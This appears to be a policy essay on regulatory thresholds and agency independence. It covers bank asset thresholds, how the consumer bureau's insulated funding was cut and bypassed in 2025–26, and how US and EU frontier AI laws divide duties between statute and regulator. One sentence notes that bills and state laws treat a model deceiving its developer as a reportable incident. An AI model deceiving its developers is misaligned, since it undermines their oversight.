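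Regulators and legislators have recently taken up indexing thresholds. *End the static around bank asset thresholds* (Mondres, 2026) surveys their progress for the American Bankers Association, which supports indexing. In November 2025 the FDIC raised and indexed several thresholds for smaller banks. The March 2026 capital proposals would index some of their thresholds. In June the FDIC proposed raising the threshold for its own wind-down plan requirement from $50 billion to $100 billion, and the line between "small" and "large" banks in its insurance charges from $10 billion to $30 billion, with adjustments for inflation after that.

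The House has passed the Main Street Capital Access Act, which would set up a process for regulators to review and update thresholds. A separate bill from Representative Andy Barr would directly raise dozens of statutory thresholds, then adjust them for GDP every five years starting in 2031, according to Congress.wiki's *Community Bank Regulatory Tailoring Act* (2026).

Supporters of indexing disagree about which measure to use. Fed governor Christopher Waller argued for GDP because a bank's importance to the financial system depends on its size relative to the economy (Federal Reserve, 2026). GDP is a better choice than total bank assets, which grow fastest in a lending boom. A threshold tied to bank assets would therefore release banks from the rules at the worst time.

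Bowman suggested in January 2026 that regulators adjust thresholds for GDP, Banking Dive reported. This would raise the thresholds in the 2019 rule by 41.8%, according to *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion, and the $250 billion threshold about $355 billion. Five banks would drop out of the second-lightest category, and Synchrony and Flagstar (formerly New York Community) would no longer count as large banks.

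The Fed's $100 billion threshold is already close to what the 2010 threshold of $50 billion would be today if it had grown with GDP. Mondres argues that indexing preserves the judgment behind the original number, but raising the threshold to $142 billion would preserve the judgment of 2019, when regulators had just loosened the rules.

### A remedy for each kind of failure

The $50 billion threshold was easy to amend because few people would defend it. In the earlier worked example, a statute set at 7 was changed because even the senator who could have blocked the change thought it was too strict. Sponsors can reduce this risk by choosing a number that their experts will still support several years later. A threshold of $100 billion, indexed from the start, would have met most of Tarullo's and Frank's objections. The banks above it would still have lobbied for relief, but with weaker allies.

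Indexing is the right remedy for drift if the statute names the measure and the starting year. Otherwise, each adjustment becomes another chance to raise the threshold. Indexing also requires a suitable index, which does not exist for some thresholds, such as those for training compute in AI laws.

Avoidance is harder to prevent. Hou and Warusawitharana suggest requirements that increase gradually with size, or a test that combines several measures, so that a bank gains less by staying just under one number. The 2019 rule did some of both, but banks still bunched just below the thresholds. The rule was also so complicated that SVB regularly hired consultants to help it prepare for the next category.

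Tarullo advised letting regulators impose extra requirements on a bank below the threshold if it looks risky. But SVB's supervisors were reluctant to apply large-bank standards early because they thought the Fed's leaders did not want them to. The rules measured SVB's size as an average over four quarters, so it did not officially pass $100 billion until June 2021, and its first stress test was still a year away when it failed. A statute could shorten the phase-in for fast-growing companies rather than rely on supervisors' discretion.

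## Whether independent funding protected the consumer bureau

The Federal Reserve, whose supervisors were slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank, earns its own money and never has to ask Congress for a budget. In 2010 Congress gave the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a share of that money so that later majorities could not cut its funding through yearly spending bills. This protected the bureau fairly well from Congress until 2025, but it has protected it less from its own directors. Judges have ruled that a director must request money, but the director still largely decides how much.

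### How the money reaches the bureau

Each quarter the director decides how much is "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work and asks the Fed for it. The Fed must transfer that amount, up to a yearly cap. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) describes how Congress protected this money. The appropriations committees may not review it, and the bureau can keep whatever it doesn't spend. Unlike at most agencies, the White House budget office cannot control when the bureau gets its money, and the Fed has no say in how the bureau uses it.

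The cap is a share of what the Fed spent on its own operations in 2009, which was $4.98 billion. Congress set the share at 10% for fiscal year 2011, 11% for 2012 and 12% from 2013 on. (A federal fiscal year begins the previous October.) After 2013 the cap rises with an index of what state and local governments pay their workers. For fiscal year 2025 the calculation was:

- 12% × $4.98 billion = $597.6 million, the cap for 2013
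- $597.6 million × 1.377, for growth in the index since 2013 = $823 million

Because the base year is fixed, the Fed cannot reduce the bureau's funding by cutting its own costs. The yearly increase also needs no vote, so opponents of the bureau cannot hold down its budget by blocking the increase, as they can with the SEC.

The bureau's funding is still public money. The Fed normally sends its profits to the Treasury, so each dollar the bureau receives usually leaves the Treasury with a dollar less. The cap on the bureau's funding therefore directly affected the federal budget, which turned out to be a weakness in 2025.

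### Where other financial regulators get their money

The table uses the Congressional Research Service's figures for 2024.

| Regulator | Spending | Main source of money | Does Congress vote on it every year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC | $441 million | General tax revenue | Yes |
| SEC | $3.1 billion | Fees on the securities industry | Yes, apart from a $100 million reserve |
| Consumer bureau | $748 million | Transfers from the Fed | No |
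| Comptroller of the Currency | $1.3 billion | Fees on national banks | No |
| FDIC | $2.5 billion | Deposit insurance premiums | No |
| Federal Reserve | $8.2 billion | Interest on its securities and loans | No |

Congress decides how much the SEC can spend, and the SEC adjusts its fees to cover that amount. The Comptroller sets its own fees and budget, but it can lose fees when banks switch regulators. The consumer bureau can't lose funding this way, because the companies it oversees don't pay for it.

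Dodd-Frank also created the Office of Financial Research, a part of the Treasury that collects data on risks to the financial system. The largest bank holding companies fund it through assessments, so Congress does not vote on its budget either. But the Treasury controls that budget, and the first Trump administration cut the office's funding and staff in 2018 without needing congressional approval.

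### The director who asked for nothing

The bureau's first director resigned in November 2017, and President Trump named Mick Mulvaney acting director. Mulvaney was also the White House budget director. Congress had kept the budget office out of the bureau's funding, but the head of that office now decided how much money the bureau requested. For the second quarter of fiscal year 2018, he requested none. He paid the bills from the bureau's savings, which fell by $120 million. Over the full year, the bureau requested $282 million less than the cap allowed.

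Between 2017 and 2020 the bureau's spending fell by 1.3% a year, while spending at the SEC, which relies on a yearly appropriation, grew by 4.8% a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The SEC's spending had also grown faster from 2014 to 2017, by 13% a year against the bureau's 5.8%. The two agencies do different work, and Congress would probably have been much less generous to the bureau than to the SEC, because the bureau had more opponents. Even so, these figures are evidence against the view that insulated funding guarantees a steady budget.

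Ordinary appropriations also limit the president in a way that the bureau's funding does not. When Congress appropriates money for an agency, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts the president's power to leave it unspent. Congress had the bureau's director decide how much money the bureau needs, so a director who wants it to do less can choose a very low amount.

### Who can fire the director

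In Dodd-Frank, Congress had tried to make a hostile director less likely. It gave the director a five-year term and let the president end it early only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. Seila Law, a law firm resisting the bureau's demand for documents, challenged that limit, and in 2020 the Supreme Court struck it down by 5 votes to 4. The majority objected to giving so much power to one person whom the president could not freely remove.

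The Court also thought the bureau's independent funding made the director's protection from removal more objectionable, because a president could not use the yearly budget to influence the agency. It left the bureau and its funding in place, but each new president could now replace the director immediately.

Presidents of both parties have used this power. On his first day in office, President Biden got Kathy Kraninger, a Trump appointee, to resign almost three years before her term ended. Trump fired Biden's appointee, Rohit Chopra, early in 2025. Without *Seila Law*, Chopra could have stayed until the fall of 2026. Trump soon put Russell Vought in charge. Like Mulvaney, Vought was also the White House budget director.

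After 2020, supporters of the bureau could still have asked Congress to replace the director with a commission, because a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, let Congress protect members of independent commissions from dismissal. The Supreme Court removed that option too on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. By a vote of 6 to 3, it overturned the precedent and upheld Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. Slaughter was not told of any failing, only that keeping her did not fit the administration's priorities.

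*Slaughter* changed nothing for the bureau's current leadership, since the president could already fire the director. It matters more for agencies such as the SEC, and for anyone designing a new one. Separate funding may now be the strongest protection from the president that Congress can offer most regulators. But the bureau's experience suggests that it offers limited protection if the president chooses the person who requests the money.

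### The constitutional challenge

A trade group for payday lenders challenged the bureau's funding in court. The Constitution lets the government spend money only if Congress has appropriated it by law, and the group argued that Congress had given away its power to appropriate money by letting the bureau choose its own budget indefinitely. The Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed. If that decision had stood, companies could have used it to challenge almost everything the bureau had done.

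The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *CFPB v. CFSA* in May 2024, by 7 votes to 2. The majority held that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes it may be spent on. The bureau's statute does both, and the Constitution does not require Congress to approve the funding again every year. The decision clearly favored insulated funding in general, but Congress could still change the bureau's funding.

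The lender ACE Cash Express then argued more narrowly that the bureau could not use the Fed's money to sue the company while the Fed was losing money. The argument failed in court, but the bureau's own leaders soon adopted a version of it.

### Congress cuts the cap

Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2024 but fell short of 60 Senate seats, so they used budget reconciliation. They considered very different versions of the bill.

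| Version | Share of the Fed's 2009 expenses | Does it count pay growth since 2013? | Cap for fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank | 12% | Yes | $823 million |
| House bill, May 2025 | 5% | No | $249 million |
| First Senate draft, June 2025 | 0% | Not applicable | Zero |
| Final law, July 2025 | 6.5% | Yes | $446 million |

Indexing made a large difference to these numbers. If the House had kept its 5% but adjusted for pay growth since 2013, its cap would have been about $343 million. The House bill would also have taken back most of the bureau's savings, roughly $338 million at the time.

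Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, wrote the draft that would have set the cap at zero. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, reportedly found that this broke the Byrd rule, which limits reconciliation to genuine budget measures (the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding* (2025)). Scott then settled on 6.5%, which presumably looked like a saving rather than a way to abolish the agency, as a cap of zero had. The Congressional Budget Office expected the final cut to save $2 billion over ten years.

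Opponents of the cut offered an amendment to keep the old cap, but a budget rule blocked it and they lacked the 60 Senate votes needed to waive the rule. The cut was thus protected by a supermajority requirement similar to the one that had protected the bureau's statute for fifteen years.

The bureau's funding cap was permanent law with a direct effect on the budget, so a bare Senate majority could cut it by 46% through budget reconciliation. Cutting the SEC's yearly budget normally takes 60 senators. The drafters of Dodd-Frank probably did not expect the bureau's funding to be easier to cut than the SEC's. The same majority could not have used reconciliation to repeal the bureau's power to write rules or the duties Congress had given it.

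The cut did not immediately leave the bureau short of money, because Chopra had already drawn $494 million in the first half of the fiscal year. That was more than the new full-year cap and 61% of the bureau's planned budget for the year. Whether or not he drew it as a precaution, the money kept the bureau running for most of 2025.

### The theory of "combined earnings"

Vought had announced in February 2025 that he would request no more money that fiscal year, because he thought the bureau's savings were "excessive". The savings fell from about $350 million in April to $115 million at the end of September, and the bureau expected to run out of money early in 2026. In November it told a court that it could not legally request more.

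This claim came from the Office of Legal Counsel, which writes the Justice Department's formal legal opinions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *District Court Refuses to Modify Preliminary Injunction Against CFPB* (2025) explains the reasoning. Under Dodd-Frank, the Fed pays the bureau from the "combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System", and the office took "earnings" to mean profits. The Fed had been losing money since September 2022, when rising interest rates began to push its expenses above its income. By that definition, it had no earnings from which to pay the bureau.

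The theory was new but not absurd, since investors do use "earnings" to mean profit. The bill's history also gives it some support. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) points out that Congress dropped an early version that would have made the Fed fund the bureau regardless of the Fed's earnings. The article argues that courts should not restore what Congress took out, and that an unconditional order to pay would raise doubts about whether Congress had appropriated the money.

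But this history is just as consistent with Congress naming the Fed's revenue as the source of the bureau's money. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief for current and former members of Congress, objected that the bureau would lose its funding whenever the Fed had a bad year. That could easily happen during an economic shock, when consumers might need the bureau most. The bureau would also have to go back to Congress for money, which the drafters had taken care to avoid. In the previous Congress, opponents of the bureau had introduced bills to ban transfers while the Fed was losing money, which suggests they thought the law allowed such transfers.

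Three federal trial judges have rejected the theory:

- On December 30, 2025, Amy Berman Jackson in Washington called it a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, according to Mealey's' *CFPB Firings Preliminary Injunction Clarified After En Banc Rehearing Granted* (2026). She noted that the transfers had gone ahead "seamlessly" since 2011, even in the years of losses, Banking Dive reported.
- On March 13, 2026, a judge in California ruled for three nonprofit groups that rely on the bureau's work. He held that the director must request funding and has no authority to decide whether the Fed has enough earnings, as Orrick's *District court rules CFPB must continue requesting funding from the Fed* (2026) explains. He also permanently barred the bureau from relying on the Justice Department's opinion (Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026)).
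- On September 25, 2026, Ann Aiken in Oregon ruled for a coalition of more than 20 states, which used the bureau's complaint system to look for fraud. She declared that "combined earnings" means everything the Fed takes in before expenses, and that the Fed must transfer whatever the director has found necessary.

Aiken also found that Vought had violated the separation of powers through "the frustration of a lawful appropriations system devised by Congress". The government had not appealed her decision by November 10, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. A higher court could still disagree in one of these cases. The question is less urgent now because the Fed had returned to profit by March 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue to Ask Federal Reserve for Funds* (2026)). It will matter again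 the next time the Fed loses money.

Here the statute did protect the bureau. It said the Fed "shall" make the transfers, so the bureau's employees, the nonprofits and the states could ask a court to enforce a specific duty. If Congress had funded the bureau through yearly appropriations and then failed to pass one, no judge could have ordered Congress to pass it.

But the rulings leave the size of the request mostly to the director. After Jackson's order, Vought asked for $145 million for the first three months of 2026 and $75.8 million for the next three. Chopra had averaged $247 million a quarter in his last two requests.

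### The layoffs

The bureau had 1,758 employees in fiscal year 2024. In 2025 Vought tried to cut that number to 207. The employees' union sued, and in March 2025 Judge Jackson issued an injunction against dismantling the bureau while the case went on. Her reasons mainly concerned the duties Dodd-Frank gives the bureau, such as handling consumers' complaints, rather than its funding. She thought Vought was making the bureau unable to perform those duties.

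In August 2025 a D.C. Circuit appeals panel threw out the injunction. It held that most of the union's claims belonged in the separate system for federal employment disputes, and that the rest did not challenge a final decision that a court could review. In December the full court canceled the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Remands NTEU v. CFPB to District Court* (2026)). The bureau then produced a milder plan to cut its staff from 1,174 to 556 (Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026)).

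The new plan relied on the lower cap. The CFPB (2026) argued that it would be "mathematically impossible" to obey the law without cutting staff, because pay alone had come to $526.4 million in the previous administration's budget, more than the fiscal year 2026 cap of about $467 million. The bureau estimated that it would need $268.6 million from the Fed for the second half of the year without layoffs and $181.1 million with them.

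Doubling those figures gives a rough full-year estimate. The bureau would need about $537 million without layoffs, $70 million over the cap, and about $362 million with them, $105 million under it. So the cut in the cap can explain some of the layoffs, but the plan went well beyond what the cap required.

In *NTEU v. Vought* (2026), the full D.C. Circuit refused on June 19 to let the layoffs begin. It sent the new plan to Judge Jackson to consider first, declined to give her a 45-day deadline, and put the appeal on hold. The court did not rule on whether the injunction was right, although some press reports said it had upheld it. It has therefore not yet decided how far a president can shrink an agency that Congress created.

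The two sides then agreed to wait for a new director. In July, Jackson paused the dispute over the plan until 60 days after the Senate confirms Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee, or until January 3, 2027, if it does not confirm him (Banking Dive). The injunction stays in force in the meantime. In the spring, the administration had warned that the bureau could run out of money for its existing staff as soon as October (Bloomberg Government, *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings*). By July, the bureau's chief financial officer was telling the court that the bureau had enough (Orrick, 2026).

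Johnson, a Capital One executive, was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. The Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 on September 17 to send his nomination to the full Senate (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). At his hearing, he declined to support eliminating the bureau and called it "a creature of statute" (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB*, 2026). Mark Paoletta has been acting director since August 1.

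The bureau lost a third of its staff between fiscal year 2024 and March 2026, even before any mass layoff. Its funding still pays the remaining staff, but only the bureau's leaders can open a case. AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026) described the bureau as having "largely been inoperable" since Trump returned to office, with much of its activity aimed at undoing earlier work.

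### The argument for a yearly vote

Many of the bureau's critics want Congress to vote on its budget, as it does for the SEC, rather than abolish it. They start from the constitutional principle that elected legislators should control public money. A yearly vote lets legislators review an agency's performance and change its priorities, for instance by giving it more money for one task or barring it from spending on another. Members of Congress have complained that the bureau's independence from this process allowed "knee-buckling" regulation.

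Critics can also point out that the bureau is more independent than its mission seems to require. Few people want politicians to set interest rates, but consumer protection involves trade-offs that voters reasonably disagree about, such as whether stricter rules on payday loans are worth it if some people can no longer get these loans. The usual argument for independent regulators, that they need technical expertise, is weaker when the hard part of a decision is political.

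Critics also object to the power of a single director. The Congressional Research Service links the large swings in the bureau's budget to the director's nearly unilateral control over it. Spending on the director's office grew quickly under both parties, nearly doubling between 2021 and 2024 as Chopra hired political advisers. In 2024 the median pay grade at the bureau's Washington offices was about $29,000 higher than on the standard federal scale. An appropriations committee would at least have questioned these expenses before funding them.

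Supporters reply that the bureau answers to Congress in other ways. The Senate confirms its permanent directors, who are supposed to testify to both chambers twice a year. The GAO audits its accounts annually, and the cap limits its spending. Congress also cut the bureau's maximum budget almost in half in the 2025 law, which is good evidence against the claim that the bureau was beyond Congress's control.

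Yearly appropriations might not have reduced the bureau's budget. In 2024 a House committee approved a spending bill that would have moved the bureau to yearly appropriations and authorized $650 million for fiscal year 2025. This was $161 million less than Chopra planned to spend, but $204 million more than the cap Congress set a year later. However, the proposal never became law, and the committee could have offered much less the next year.

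The independence of the bureau's funding probably protected its rules more than the amount did. In December 2015, Congress used a spending law to stop the SEC from finishing a rule on companies' political spending, and it renewed the ban for years. A ban like this could not have stopped the bureau, because the bureau's money did not come from spending laws. In 2017, opponents of its arbitration rule had to use the Congressional Review Act, which they could do only because the rule was new.

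The critics are right that the director has too much discretion over the budget, but that discretion has also hurt the bureau. Congress could reduce the director's discretion by making the Fed transfer a minimum amount every quarter, whether or not the director asks. This would have ruled out Mulvaney's request for zero dollars and Vought's refusal to request funds, and it would have given Congress a more predictable budget to oversee. A later majority could still cut the minimum through reconciliation, and a director could still decline to spend the money.

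## How AI laws and bills divide the work between statute and regulator

Mulvaney and Vought could weaken the consumer bureau from the inside because so much of Dodd-Frank's consumer law depends on one agency. AI laws and bills vary widely in how much they share this weakness. California wrote companies' duties into its statute and left regulators very little to decide. The European Union's law and several bills in Congress leave officials much more to decide.

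Most of these laws apply to frontier models, which in AI statutes are general-purpose models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds a stated threshold. The American laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European law sets it at 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

| Instrument | What binds without further rules | What it leaves to officials | Who can move the thresholds | Who pays the regulator | Who enforces |
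|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Very little | The legislature, up or down | The state budget | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Further reporting rules | The legislature, up or down | Large developers, through fees | State attorney general |
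| EU AI Act, in stages since 2025 | Documentation, risk assessment, incident reports | Technical standards, codes of practice, thresholds | The European Commission, up or down | The EU budget | The Commission, for general-purpose models |
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | Reports on very large training runs | The detailed reporting rules and final definitions | The Commerce Department, up or down | Yearly appropriations | The Commerce Department |
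| FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026 | Safety frameworks, yearly audits, model reports | Minimum standards for frameworks, licenses for outside verifiers | The regulator, but only up | Developers' fees for the registry, apparently appropriations for the rest | US attorney general, and state ones that opt in |

### State laws that hardly need a regulator

Under SB 53, any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model. According to the National Law Review, if such a company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days.

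None of this depends on an agency rule, so a hostile appointee cannot delay it. But the duties are mild. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company can therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in the top tier.

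The bill became weaker as its sponsors tried to win over its opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the changes to lobbying by the technology industry. According to an analysis from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

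In place of that power, the California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026. The legislature can ignore the recommendations, so they may come to nothing, as the SEC's study of how companies choose rating agencies did.

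This change prevents a future attorney general from exempting most developers by raising the threshold. It also means that updating an outdated threshold requires a new bill. That matters less in California than it would in Congress, because the state senate has no filibuster and a simple majority can pass most bills. For the same reason, SB 53 is easier to repeal than a federal statute would be.

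Some of the law's supporters see it mainly as a way to learn enough to write better rules later. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. In November 2026, California announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would probably give regulators more to decide.

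New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but also creates a regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, can write further rules and charges large developers for its costs. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers must disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

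Illinois restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its law, SB 315, also starts in January 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits suit a state that does not want to build a large agency, since outside experts do the checking. But they do not begin until 2028, and the swaps ban in Dodd-Frank showed that an industry can use a long delay to weaken a rule before its main costs arrive.

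AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider consensus on publishing frameworks. This requirement may be fairly durable, since it is the least demanding part of the laws and companies that already publish a framework for California lose little if New York requires one too.

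### European deadlines that depended on late standards

The EU AI Act of 2024 delegates much more. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes it poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

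A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model based on its abilities and number of users. The Commission can also adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that changes technical parts of an EU law unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

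Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million.

EU legislators postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Most of those rules had a fixed start date of August 2, 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to comply. The rules will now start in December 2027 for most of these uses and in August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

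As written, the fixed date resembled a statutory hammer, but moving the date was apparently easier than finishing the standards. A hammer works only if its target cannot get legislators to postpone it. The delay is also some evidence against Coffee's view that the EU is slow to reverse its reforms, since the EU postponed these rules before most of them had applied.

### An executive order and its successor

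President Biden's executive order of October 2023 reached companies faster than any of these statutes. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³. Both thresholds applied only until the department set its own.

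The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than fifteen months. He could do this without a vote in Congress, notice and comment, or any finding that the order had failed. The order's 10²⁶ threshold outlasted its requirements and is now in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

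The Trump administration now uses executive action too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, the White House's AI task force, gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Another president could drop that policy as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill developed from a nearly 300-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

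The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide developers into tiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the thresholds:

| Tier | Test | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
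| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate |

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to complete each of three rulemakings, which would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, govern the licensing of verifiers, and define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. The agencies implementing Dodd-Frank missed most of their early deadlines, and a new office with no staff would probably struggle to meet these.

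The consequences of missing these deadlines would vary. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), large developers would have to publish a framework a year after enactment even if the rule on minimum requirements was late, because the bill itself lists what a framework must cover. The duty to hire a verifier is weaker because it starts one year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for a client. An Under Secretary could therefore delay the strictest part of the law indefinitely by never licensing one.

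Enforcement has a similar weak point. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could sue if the Justice Department did not. But states would have to opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary wrote none, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in.

Funding would be only partly insulated from yearly appropriations. Large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of the registry in which they must enroll. The fee clause does not cover the expensive work of licensing verifiers and reading incident reports, which would apparently depend on appropriations. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no fixed term.

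The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Developers could challenge an order quickly, and the government would bear the burden of proof. These limits would protect companies from an overeager secretary, but nobody outside the government could force the secretary to act.

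Supporters thought the bill's flexibility was its main strength. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. He argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", according to Capitol Releases. Geithner had made much the same argument about bank capital.

### How preemption dropped out of the bills

The hardest argument in Congress has been about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The June draft proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written", because it would have overridden so many state laws.

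The July bill was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside auditing and verification, or report incidents. States could still have regulated how people use AI and protected minors. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted, although the word "new" left some doubt about whether it covered statutes already in force.

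By then the drafters had also moved closer to the states on substance. The July bill treats a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident, as the state laws do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out that the June draft did not include this provision.

In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it too would have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Later that month, Saxena found that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

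The position changed within about ten weeks. Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, followed by a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

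| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | Outside verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
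| Backers | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve.

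Much of that strength depends on who runs CAISI, because the draft allows it to set those limits but does not require it to. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

The MONITOR Act handles an inactive regulator better. If officials do nothing, developers cannot release their models, so developers would want the regulator funded and staffed, much as waste companies wanted the EPA to finish its standards. A regulator that approved everything would defeat the purpose of the requirement, and a slow one might provoke Congress into repealing it.

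Staffing would matter under any of these bills. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposal for pre-release testing, observed that such a requirement works only as well as CAISI can keep up with new models. It also questioned whether a private industry of assessors is needed, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government might test their models faster and more independently itself.

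Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). This should make the whole system harder to undo, because if state laws remain, opponents have to win in California, New York and Illinois as well as at the federal level. Under the July bill, a lax Under Secretary could have left developers with weak federal rules that states could not supplement.

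The drawback is that companies may face many slightly different laws. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns of a growing patchwork if five or ten more states write their own definitions. That concern is reasonable mostly for rules that conflict, because a company can usually satisfy several reporting laws by meeting the strictest.

None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three.

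### Why a compute threshold drifts

The training-compute threshold is already out of date in one important respect. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) focused mainly on this disclosure.

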